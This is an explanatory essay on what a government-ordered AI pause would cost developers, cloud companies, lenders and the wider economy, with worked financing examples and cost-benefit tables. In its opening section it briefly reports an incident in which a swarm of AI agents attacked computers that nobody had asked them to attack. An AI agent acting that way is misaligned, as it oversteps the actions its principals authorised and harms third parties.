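# What a mandatory AI pause would cost developers and their financiers

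## What a mandatory pause would stop and who pays for AI computing

A mandatory AI pause is a government order that makes companies stop training more capable AI models, and stop using existing models for AI research, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. Much of the dispute over its cost concerns buildings and chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing capacity, and borrowed money pays for a growing share of it.

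Calls for a pause grew louder in 2026 as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned that this process could outrun people's ability to control the systems, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants legal speed limits, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. No general pause order is in force. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills before the US Congress in early December 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

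### Three restrictions with different costs

People use "pause" for orders that would affect quite different parts of the industry. A research pause stops AI-driven AI research and the training of more capable models, while developers keep selling the models they have, so their income continues, at least at first. But the accelerators (chips built for AI computing, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) that a developer reserved for training lose their purpose, and the developer still has to pay for them.

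A sales withdrawal takes models already on the market away from customers. It cuts off the income a developer uses to pay its computing bill, so it would endanger the developer much sooner than a research pause would.

A construction halt stops officials and builders from approving, connecting or building new data centers, but lets existing ones keep operating. Landowners, contractors, utilities and companies with equipment on order bear the costs. Owners of finished data centers may gain, because their capacity becomes scarcer.

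Of the possible restrictions, construction halts have the most visible record. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order pausing permits for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It was the first statewide halt in the country, and it came while more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking connection to the state's grid (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the order stopped $10 billion of development. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

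These cases are useful evidence about permits, land and delayed projects, but they are a poor guide to a research pause because a construction halt and a research pause push the price of computing in opposite directions. A construction halt holds back new supply while demand keeps growing, so existing machines should rent for more. A research pause leaves those machines in place but removes one of their main uses, which should lower their rental price.

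The closest thing to evidence on a research pause is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. On November 30, 2026, the company said it had put the training off by at least six weeks, and its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The short delay did not frighten investors. But their reaction is weak evidence about an order of unknown length that bound every developer, because Anthropic chose the delay and can end it when it likes, its existing models stayed on sale, and one morning's share price reflects much else.

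Restricting one activity can also slow another. A developer that trains nothing new for two years needs fewer new buildings, so a long research pause would probably slow construction even if no rule restricted it.

### The path of a customer's dollar

A chatbot's customers pay its developer, which rents machines from a cloud company. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a newer and usually more indebted company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out accelerators). It often leases the data center from a separate owner, which has borrowed money to build it and buy the chips.

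In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company wants a data center that costs $10 billion, with $6 billion going to accelerators and $4 billion to the building and its power supply. To keep the debt off its own accounts, the company arranges for a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the site. Investors put in $2 billion and lenders put in $8 billion. The cloud company then leases the site for seven years at $1.8 billion a year. The vehicle pays the lenders about $1.5 billion of that rent each year, which repays the loan over the seven years at 7% interest, and the investors keep the other $0.3 billion.

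The cloud company then rents the whole site to a developer under a take-or-pay contract, which commits the developer to paying $2.4 billion a year for five years whether or not it uses the machines. The developer uses half the capacity for training and half for serving, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. Its customers pay it $3 billion a year.

The developer spends 20 cents of each dollar from those customers on staff and other costs and pays the other 80 cents to the cloud company. The cloud company spends 10 cents on electricity and upkeep, keeps 10, and pays the vehicle 60 in rent. Of that rent, 50 cents goes to the vehicle's lenders and 10 to its investors. The chip maker gets none of this dollar because the vehicle paid it in full at the start, mostly with the lenders' money, which customers' payments repay over the next seven years. In a pause, the chip maker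 would lose its next orders but would not have to return the $6 billion.

If lenders doubt that a young developer or an indebted cloud company can keep paying for that long, they can ask for a backstop, a promise by a stronger company or a government to pay if the tenant or borrower does not. For example, the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

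Actual deals follow the example fairly closely. According to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, a vehicle named Beignet Investor financed Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana with $27 billion in loans from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, and $3 billion of equity from the investment firm Blue Owl. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes the usual pattern. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake in the vehicle, commits to long leases or purchases of capacity, and may add guarantees. The paper calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Banks also extend credit lines to the vehicles.

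The real chain is more fragile than a row of matched contracts would be, for two reasons. The first is that a company's leases can outlast its contracts with tenants. In the example, the cloud company owes rent for seven years but has a tenant for only five. CoreWeave signs leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter terms, which worries some of its investors, according to press reports collected in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026).

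Part of the money also circulates between developers and their suppliers. Developers spend investors' money as well as customers' payments, and some of those investors are their own suppliers. Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, given to the US Senate's banking committee, lists over a trillion dollars of deals between OpenAI and other technology companies, including a plan for data centers full of Nvidia's systems in return for a $100 billion investment by Nvidia. Money invested this way goes from the chip maker to the developer and returns to the chip maker as sales revenue. If that flow stops, the supplier loses revenue and the value of its stake at the same time.

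Until recently, technology companies built data centers mostly out of their own income. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected the scale of planned investment to push them toward borrowing, with private credit playing a fast-growing part. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the five largest AI hyperscalers had sold more bonds in 2026 by late June than in all of 2025, and private credit's share of AI financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Lenders have since grown warier. By Parekh's figures, AI companies worldwide sold $113 billion of new debt in June and only $23 billion in September. A pause ordered now would affect companies that already find it harder to raise money.

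### Sunk, avoidable and continuing costs

The cost of a pause to a company depends on which of its expenses the order can still affect. The $10 billion spent on the hypothetical data center is a sunk cost. It is gone with or without a pause, so it isn't a cost of the pause. But the order can destroy the site's remaining value, which depends on what somebody would pay to use it from now on.

Avoidable costs are those a company escapes by stopping. Idle accelerators draw far less electricity, and a developer barred from training its next model need not hire people or order chips for it. Much of the AI spending reported in the news is avoidable because it hasn't happened yet. Myers West cites plans by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $700 billion in 2026, and the Bank of England notes that analysts expect the five AI hyperscalers to invest more than $1 trillion in 2028 alone.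 If a pause led companies to cancel part of that investment, they would lose the profit they hoped to make on it but keep the money, except where they had already signed binding orders.

Continuing costs do the most harm during a pause because they fall due whatever the company does. They include take-or-pay fees, rent, interest and the wages of people it wants to keep. A developer with large continuing costs and little income can fail even if its technology is as valuable as before.

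The same expense can be a sunk cost for one company and a continuing cost for another. The vehicle has already paid for the accelerators, while the cloud company pays for them over time through rent. Adding the site's $10 billion price to the $12.6 billion of rent due over seven years therefore counts most of the site twice.

### Counting each loss once

If a government ordered a one-year research pause, the training half of the hypothetical data center would go idle. If the developer honored its take-or-pay commitment, it would pay $1.2 billion for machines it could not use as planned. Everyone further along the chain would still be paid, so the developer would bear the whole loss.

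If the developer cannot pay for the idle half, the shortfall moves along the chain. The cloud company misses $1.2 billion in fees, saves $0.1 billion on electricity and, in its turn, withholds half the rent. The vehicle passes what rent it gets to the lenders and still falls short. With no backstop, the year looks like this, in billions of dollars:

| Who | Income that fails to arrive | Payments withheld or saved | Own loss |
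|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle's investors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lenders | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The total loss is only $1.1 billion, because most of the money each company fails to receive is money it would have passed on. Each company could truthfully report its figure in the first column, but adding those figures together would give $2.7 billion, and adding another $1.2 billion for "idle computing capacity" would give $3.9 billion. Including falls in share prices would also count losses twice. If the cloud company's shares fall because investors expect it to lose $0.2 billion, the fall reflects that same loss.

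A backstop shifts a loss to someone else without changing the total. If a guarantor pays the lenders their $0.6 billion, the guarantor replaces them in the last row. Adding a guarantee to the debt it covers therefore counts the same money twice. In the Broadcom case, Cape Fear Advisors found the $35 billion debt spread across four companies' filings. Adding the $29 billion Broadcom guarantee to that debt would give $64 billion, although the lenders never put in more than about $35 billion. Removing this double counting across the whole industry is hard because it depends on the terms of private contracts, and the Bank of England warns that financial firms may not know their full exposure to AI companies.

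The $1.1 billion measures losses to particular firms, not the loss to society. The missed payments are transfers, so one firm gains what another loses. When the developer, which kept the $1.2 billion it would have paid, is added to the table, the four parties together are $0.1 billion better off because they saved that much on electricity. Society loses the work the idle machines would have done. The developer had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for that work, which gives a rough idea of its private value. Its public value could be much higher if the research would have led to new medicines, or negative if the fears behind the pause are right.

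The cloud company could rent the idle half for $0.5 billion to businesses that want to run existing models, which would put the machines back to use and reduce the loss to society. The company would still collect $0.7 billion less than it was promised, but its new customers would get computing at a lower price than they could have found before.

Transfers can still turn into losses for the wider economy. Bankruptcies take up lawyers' time and leave buildings half finished, and lenders who have lost money on data centers may lend less to firms outside AI. The Bank of England modeled a collapse in AI valuations in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply. It estimated that this would take 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, with costlier credit accounting for about half of the effect. The scenario did not include a pause, and the Bank judged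 that British banks could withstand the damage. But it shows how a loss that begins as an unpaid bill between two technology companies could reach people who own no shares in either.

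## The case that a pause would cost too much

Opponents of a pause say that it would hurt people far outside the AI industry and give the market to countries that kept developing AI. President Trump took this side in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported Trump's reasoning that the US leads China and "whoever wins AI wins." Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, also rejected a slowdown. He wants the US to move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

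The economic arguments come mostly from other people, including Wall Street analysts worried about bans on new data centers and economists worried about a crash in AI shares. Few of them are writing about a research pause, and some would welcome slower construction. But together, their claims make a stronger argument than any one claim does alone.

### Money promised before anyone earned it

*Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, a marketing post by marcom for a company called PalTech, argues that a global pause is nearly impossible because $7.6 trillion of AI infrastructure is "committed" over five years. The post names no source, but the figure matches Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, which estimates the world will spend about $7.6 trillion on AI chips, data centers and power between 2026 and 2031.

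That is a six-year forecast built on projections for Nvidia, not a total of signed contracts. Only $765 billion of it falls in 2026, and about $4.6 trillion, or three-fifths, falls in 2029 or later. Companies could still avoid any of the spending they have not yet promised, and a pause would lower the forecast. The trillion dollars of deals between OpenAI and its partners that Myers West listed for the Senate is a sounder starting point, although some of those deals are only plans.

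The argument doesn't depend on the $7.6 trillion, because companies have plainly spent ahead of their income. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) found in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the yearly capital spending of five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) more than quadrupled in five years, from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time. By a rough count in Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*, four of the largest companies invested more than $560 billion in AI and data centers through 2024 and 2025, against $35 billion of revenue.

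Spending on that scale pays off only if AI earns far more in future than it does now. Investors expect much of the increase to come from better models, which a research pause would delay. On this view, a pause would take away the income that was supposed to justify the money already spent.

### How the loss would spread

A developer would have to stop work but keep paying whatever its contracts require. In the Heatmap article, Advait Arun, who studied the industry's finances for the Center for Public Enterprise, describes what could follow. One company cannot pay its leases and debts, lenders refuse to give it more time, and it sells its chips into a weak market. The low prices reduce the value of other companies' chips, including those pledged as security for loans, and more lenders pull back.

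Arun was writing about a market crash in which lenders lose confidence in AI as a business. Developers would have more income under a research pause than in his scenario, because they could still sell existing models. But a pause could start the same sequence of events if lenders had counted on growth that the pause ruled out.

Opponents argue that nothing else in the economy could fill the gap in time. Arun called data centers the only thing boosting US growth, and quoted analysts at Employ America, a research group, who wrote that losses in a technology bust would be "too large and swift to be neatly offset" by a boom elsewhere. They noted that housing and consumer durables did well after the 1990s technology boom collapsed, but only one to two years later.

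Construction workers would be among the first people outside the industry affected by a long halt. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) supports a pause in data center construction, but it cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that unions and construction trade groups expect such measures to endanger thousands of jobs. A research pause would threaten the same jobs more slowly, by reducing the need for new data centers.

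Savers would lose through the stock market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calculated that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Pension funds and ordinary savers own many of those shares, and people spend less when they feel poorer. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributed recent growth in consumer spending largely to stock gains and warned that this leaves the economy vulnerable to a collapse of the AI bubble.

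Governments would lose tax revenue as wages, profits and share prices fell. If data centers used much less power than planned, electricity customers might also have to pay for the power plants that utilities had built to supply them. Arun considers this the biggest energy risk.

### How much of the economy rests on AI investment

Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the US is spending about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centers and their equipment. That already exceeds the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. If current projections hold, Van Nieuwerburgh expects the spending to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the country's canal, railroad or highway booms.

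Opponents of a pause can also argue that it would slow economic growth. According to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The government had first reported 3.4% and raised the figure partly because of AI-driven business investment. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported that Wall Street analysts expect the political backlash against data centers to slow the economy if it reduces AI investment.

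But AI investment adds much less to US output than the amount spent, because the country imports most of the equipment. GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so US GDP stays the same. If the company cancels the order, both entries disappear and Taiwan loses the production, but US GDP still doesn't change.

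Furman assumes that the US imports about 90% of the computers that go into data centers but only 10% of the construction. At those rates, the hypothetical $10 billion site, with $6 billion of accelerators and $4 billion of building and power supply, would spend $5.8 billion on imports and $4.2 billion on American production. He puts the imported share at 75% for the boom as a whole, because equipment makes up more of the total than in this example.

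Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the latest quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. Analysts at Euler estimated that imports reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The two estimates count different things, but together they suggest that AI investment made up about a third of the quarter's growth before imports are subtracted and almost none after.

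A single quarter can be misleading, though. Kommersant linked the surge in imports to a tariff due on December 4, which gave companies a reason to buy early. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, tracked AI-related spending minus imports from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. It found that this measure contributed meaningfully to growth over the period, but the contribution varied a great deal from quarter to quarter.

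Furman's estimates avoid some of this noise because they compare today's economy with a simulated one that had no boom. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. These are his figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| All spending on data centers and their equipment | about 2.5% |
| Spending above trend | 1.3% |
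| Part of the above-trend spending produced in the US | about 0.3% |
| Increase in GDP from the buildout alone | about 0.3% |
| Increase in GDP from the buildout and the stock market boom together | about 0.6% |

If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth in the same model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession" but stresses that it is only one model. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, also expects a retreat in AI investment to slow US growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Demand could stay firm under a research pause but not under a sales withdrawal. The firm thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which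 supply the equipment, are more exposed than the US.

These estimates seriously weaken the claim that the US economy would collapse without AI investment, but they weaken the rest of the argument less. Half of the effect in Furman's table comes from the stock market, and a surprise order could lower stock prices much faster than it could slow construction. In the Bank of England's scenario, a collapse in AI valuations does much more damage to British GDP than Furman's reversal would do to US GDP. Lenders can also lose money on imported equipment. A company that borrowed to buy servers from Taiwan still owes the money if the servers go idle, and GDP does not record the fall in their value.

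There is also less reason than before to think that nothing but AI could grow. Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, said the AI buildout supports the economy but isn't the only thing driving it (quoted in Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). AI may even be holding other industries back. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and Baker cites reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers because of the boom. A halt would free some of those workers and ease the pressure on interest rates. Opponents of a pause can reply that the shift to other industries would take time, as it did after the 1990s, and that people who lose their jobs in the first year cannot wait for it.

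### Losing the market to countries that did not pause

Even if the US economy could absorb the shock, opponents would object that the country might lose a lead it could not win back. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", estimated the US lead over China at six to nine months and said that too much regulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a one-year research pause that applied only to American companies would eliminate that lead. Customers would then start switching to better models elsewhere, and some would stay with their new suppliers after the pause. American developers would return to a smaller market with the same debts.

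*The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) draws a parallel with California's Mountain Pass mine, which once anchored US production of rare-earth minerals. By 2000 its owners had cut it back sharply because of environmental concerns, new rules and cheaper Chinese competitors, and American industry came to rely on China for more than 90% of its supply. Quaglione argues that this happened because markets are good at pricing the cost of doing something but bad at pricing the cost of not doing it.

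He was arguing against halts to construction, and the parallel with rare earths fits those better than it fits a research pause. The US lost the ability to process rare earths, but it would still have its chips, data centers and finished models after a research pause. However, researchers might leave, and the models would become outdated. Market prices also omit the harm that an unsafe AI system could do to people who never bought it, so the same reasoning can support a pause.

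The argument from competition depends on rivals continuing, so it has little force against a pause that also binds China and that each side can check. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. That is some reason to doubt that China would refuse any agreement, but it is far from evidence that China would stop training.

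### Harmful and politically impossible are different claims

Evidence that a pause would do great damage is not evidence that a pause cannot happen, but people who cite the trillions at stake often move from the first claim to the second.

An opponent who argues that a research pause would do great damage has to show that developers could not cover their continuing payments by selling existing models, and that idle machines would earn little in other uses. The losses would also have to be too big for lenders and investors to absorb without cutting off credit to other businesses. The claim that developers would lose out to competitors holds only if rivals keep going during the pause and customers who leave don't come back. Much of this can be settled by examining contracts, equipment prices and loan terms.

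Even great damage would not show that a pause costs *too much*, because that depends on what the pause would prevent. Trump told reporters in September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who agrees with him will find almost any cost excessive. Someone who accepts the same figures for debt and GDP but thinks advanced AI could kill large numbers of people might tolerate a recession to reduce that risk.

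A pause could be politically impossible whatever its true cost, if officials believe the cost is high or have other reasons to refuse, and if opponents of a pause have enough influence to hold them to that position. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a president who sees AI as a contest with China and a Congress too divided to act, and judges major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. This is good evidence about the present government, but weaker evidence about what governments could do after an incident or an election. It also does not show that committed spending is the obstacle, since the reasons Trump gave were China and his doubts about the danger.

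Governments have also shown that they will stop AI projects with a lot of money behind them. New York, for example, has halted new data centers, and Bernstein and Bloom report that more than two-thirds of Americans now oppose new data centers in their communities. A national order to stop training would affect far larger interests than a state's building permits do, so New York's halt shows only that planned investment does not always prevent a government from stopping a project.

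marcom makes one prediction that later events could test: a pause will become harder to impose every year, because each new data center and chip order creates more people with a reason to oppose it. If that is correct, it is also an argument for pausing early, before the next round of commitments makes the same order more expensive.

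## The case that the cost can be borne

Supporters of a pause mostly admit that it would be expensive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for the US and China to lead. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. They concede that the treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" but argue that racing ahead would be worse. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moment "far bigger than any personal, commercial, or national interest".

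In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) says that AI investment amounts to only a year or two of US GDP growth and that Americans should get "more comfortable with losing that bet". He thinks the possible benefits and harms of very powerful AI run to quadrillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" to decide the matter.

A pause might do little to reduce the danger, so huge stakes don't by themselves justify the cost either. The rest of the case concerns why the cost may be smaller than it looks, and how much a pause would have to reduce the danger to be worth it.

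### Money already spent

The money companies have already spent shouldn't count as a cost of a pause, though opponents often cite it, because continuing doesn't bring it back. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a data center that needs another $4 billion to finish. Whether to finish depends on how the site's future earnings compare with the remaining $4 billion, not on the $6 billion already spent. If the finished site would earn $3 billion over its life, the company should abandon it. If it would earn $9 billion, finishing it brings a gain of $5 billion, and a pause that prevented this would cost the company that amount.

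A pause would cost developers and their financiers future income, but the money they have already spent is not an additional cost. Opponents of a pause can fairly reply that although sunk costs are no reason to continue, the equipment already bought may be one.

### Existing models can keep earning

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI, says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal and that the ban would cover only more powerful general systems. MIRI's treaty would also keep existing models and chips in use. Developers would still have income, and they could use some of their idle training machines to serve customers.

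But MIRI's treaty would cost companies more than a simple research pause. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the facility would have to shut. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt might need to last for decades. Income from today's models would protect companies much better against a one-year pause than against such a halt.

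It also protects developers only if the pause comes early enough. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That could mean withdrawing models from sale, which would cut off the income this argument relies on. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that point may be close.

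### Investors knew the risk and charged for it

Investors have been warned that AI could be dangerous. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledges existential risks in its prospectus. Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI.

Lenders also charge for risk. They lent $8 billion at 7% interest to the hypothetical $10 billion data center. If a safe loan paid 4%, the other three percentage points would earn them $240 million in the first year for the risk of losing money. Lenders who have collected that premium have a weaker claim to a rescue when they do lose money.

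But investors could have heard that AI might kill everyone without being warned that a government might order companies to stop training it. Lenders may have charged only for ordinary business risks, such as a tenant going bankrupt, and some accepted low interest because a backstop made the loan look safe. Many people own AI shares through pension funds and never chose the risk. If investors come to expect sudden losses from government orders, they may also charge more to finance other things, such as power lines.

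In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that the heads of AI companies face "real constraints from shareholders", but he rejects the arguments for pressing on. Supporters of a pause can still disagree about who should bear the loss. Some would pay investors nothing, on the grounds that investors knew the risk, and MIRI mentions no compensation in its summary of the treaty. Others could argue that if a pause is worth far more than it costs, taxpayers could repay investors and still come out ahead. The law might require some payment whichever side is right.

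### Why an early pause is cheaper

Each year of construction adds equipment that a later pause could strand. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Companies have yet to spend most of that, so a pause today would put much less at risk than the same pause in 2032.

However, the amount at risk doesn't rise forever. Suppose companies buy $1 trillion of chips every year, and each chip loses a fifth of its original price annually. Their chips would be worth $1 trillion at the end of the first year, $1.8 trillion at the end of the second and $3 trillion at the end of the fifth. The total would then stay at $3 trillion, because old chips would lose as much value each year as new ones added. The argument for haste is therefore strongest while spending is growing quickly, as it is now.

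Scher and colleagues worry more about enforcement. The longer governments wait, the more chips spread around the world and the more likely some state is to build a secret facility. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to stay equally strict. Inspectors would then have to deal with many small businesses and university labs that the original limit does not cover. This is one reason the treaty restricts research as well as large training runs.

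Opponents can reply that waiting would let governments learn more about which systems are dangerous and give safety researchers better AI models to study and use in their work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI developer that includes both effects. Safety research may achieve more if it happens later, but the developer has less protection in the meantime, and a late pause cannot undo what went wrong before it began.

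### How much safety would justify the cost

If a pause costs C and a disaster would cost L, the pause pays for itself when it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than C divided by L.

Suppose the pause costs $1 trillion and the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies value a life at around $10 million or more when they set safety policy. At $13 million each, the loss L is $4,420 trillion, and C/L is about 0.023 percentage points, or one chance in 4,400. The pause would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by more than that, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

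One objection is that multiplying the value of a life by a whole population gives absurd totals. The L in this example is more than 130 years of US GDP. Econlib's *end the lockdowns now* criticized a similar COVID-19 calculation, which valued 7.2 million lives at $9 million each. That calculation implied that Americans should be willing to give up three years of GDP, but losing that much would itself kill far more than 7.2 million people.

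That is a good reason not to pay anything close to L, but it is a much weaker objection to the break-even figure. A cost of $1 trillion is about $2,900 per American to remove a 1-in-4,400 chance of death, and the usual value of a life is meant for risks this small.

The other assumptions matter more:

| Assumptions | Cost ($ trillion) | Loss ($ trillion) | Chance that the pause works | Cut in risk needed if it works (percentage points) |
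|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 4,420 | 100% | 0.023 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 1 | 1,700 | 100% | 0.059 |
| The pause wipes out the whole projected buildout | 10.3 | 4,420 | 100% | 0.23 |
| The pause also delays benefits of AI | 5.3 | 4,420 | 100% | 0.12 |
| The pause will probably fail | 1 | 4,420 | 10% | 0.23 |
| All four changes together | 13.8 | 1,700 | 10% | 8.1 |

The delayed benefits here are $3 trillion of output, plus medicines that would have saved 100,000 American lives. Losing the whole buildout is harsher than any real pause, in which companies could keep the money they had not yet spent.

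No single change raises the threshold above a quarter of a percentage point, but together the changes raise it above 8 points, more than the total risk many experts estimate. Jones cites a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepted all the gloomy assumptions and put the risk at 5% should oppose the pause.

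The table leaves out everyone outside the US and all future generations, and counting them would lower the thresholds. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think governments should not base policy on future generations, because doing so could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

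Jones reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. He assumed that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and that spending could halve that risk, and found that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing it. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. By comparison, a one-time cost of $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP, and Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% to limit deaths from COVID-19. But he assumed that AI development would continue and asked how much to spend on making it safer. His results support spending heavily on safety, which may or may not include a pause.

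### What the delay would forgo

The table's estimate of $3 trillion in lost output could be far too low if advanced AI would make the economy grow much faster. Economists disagree widely about how much risk such growth would justify. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and still concluded that society should build it only if the one-time risk of extinction was below 0.28%. In slides on his research, Jones showed that people might accept a 33% risk in return for 10% growth.

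Much of the gap comes from how they value wealth. Jones gets 33% by assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich the person is. Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling adds less than the one before, so no amount of wealth is worth much risk of death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's earlier work as finding that explosive growth outweighs the risk only if people value wealth in roughly the first way or expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal.

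These limits apply to a choice between building advanced AI and never building it. A pause only delays the benefits, so it should be easier to justify than a permanent ban. However, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that temporary bans tend to grow longer, and points to US nuclear power, where capacity has barely changed since 1990 even though it is legal to build new plants.

### A pause that reduces no risk

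However large L is, a pause is worth nothing if it is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount. That could happen if less careful developers took the lead during the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want a treaty that binds both countries. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the treaty could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter most violations. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty might still fail, for example if a signatory ran a secret project.

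Even a pause that everyone obeyed would have to produce better safety methods, or the same dangers would return when it ended. In Gan's model, the developer produces those methods by devoting computing power to safety research, and it would learn nothing about safety if it used every machine to serve customers.

Gan tested an alternative in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The developer first uses all its computing power for safety research, then later resumes its original research plan and uses any spare computing power for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have gotten from AI services over five years. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which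 would be unlikely if the pause made lenders unwilling to finance new data centers.

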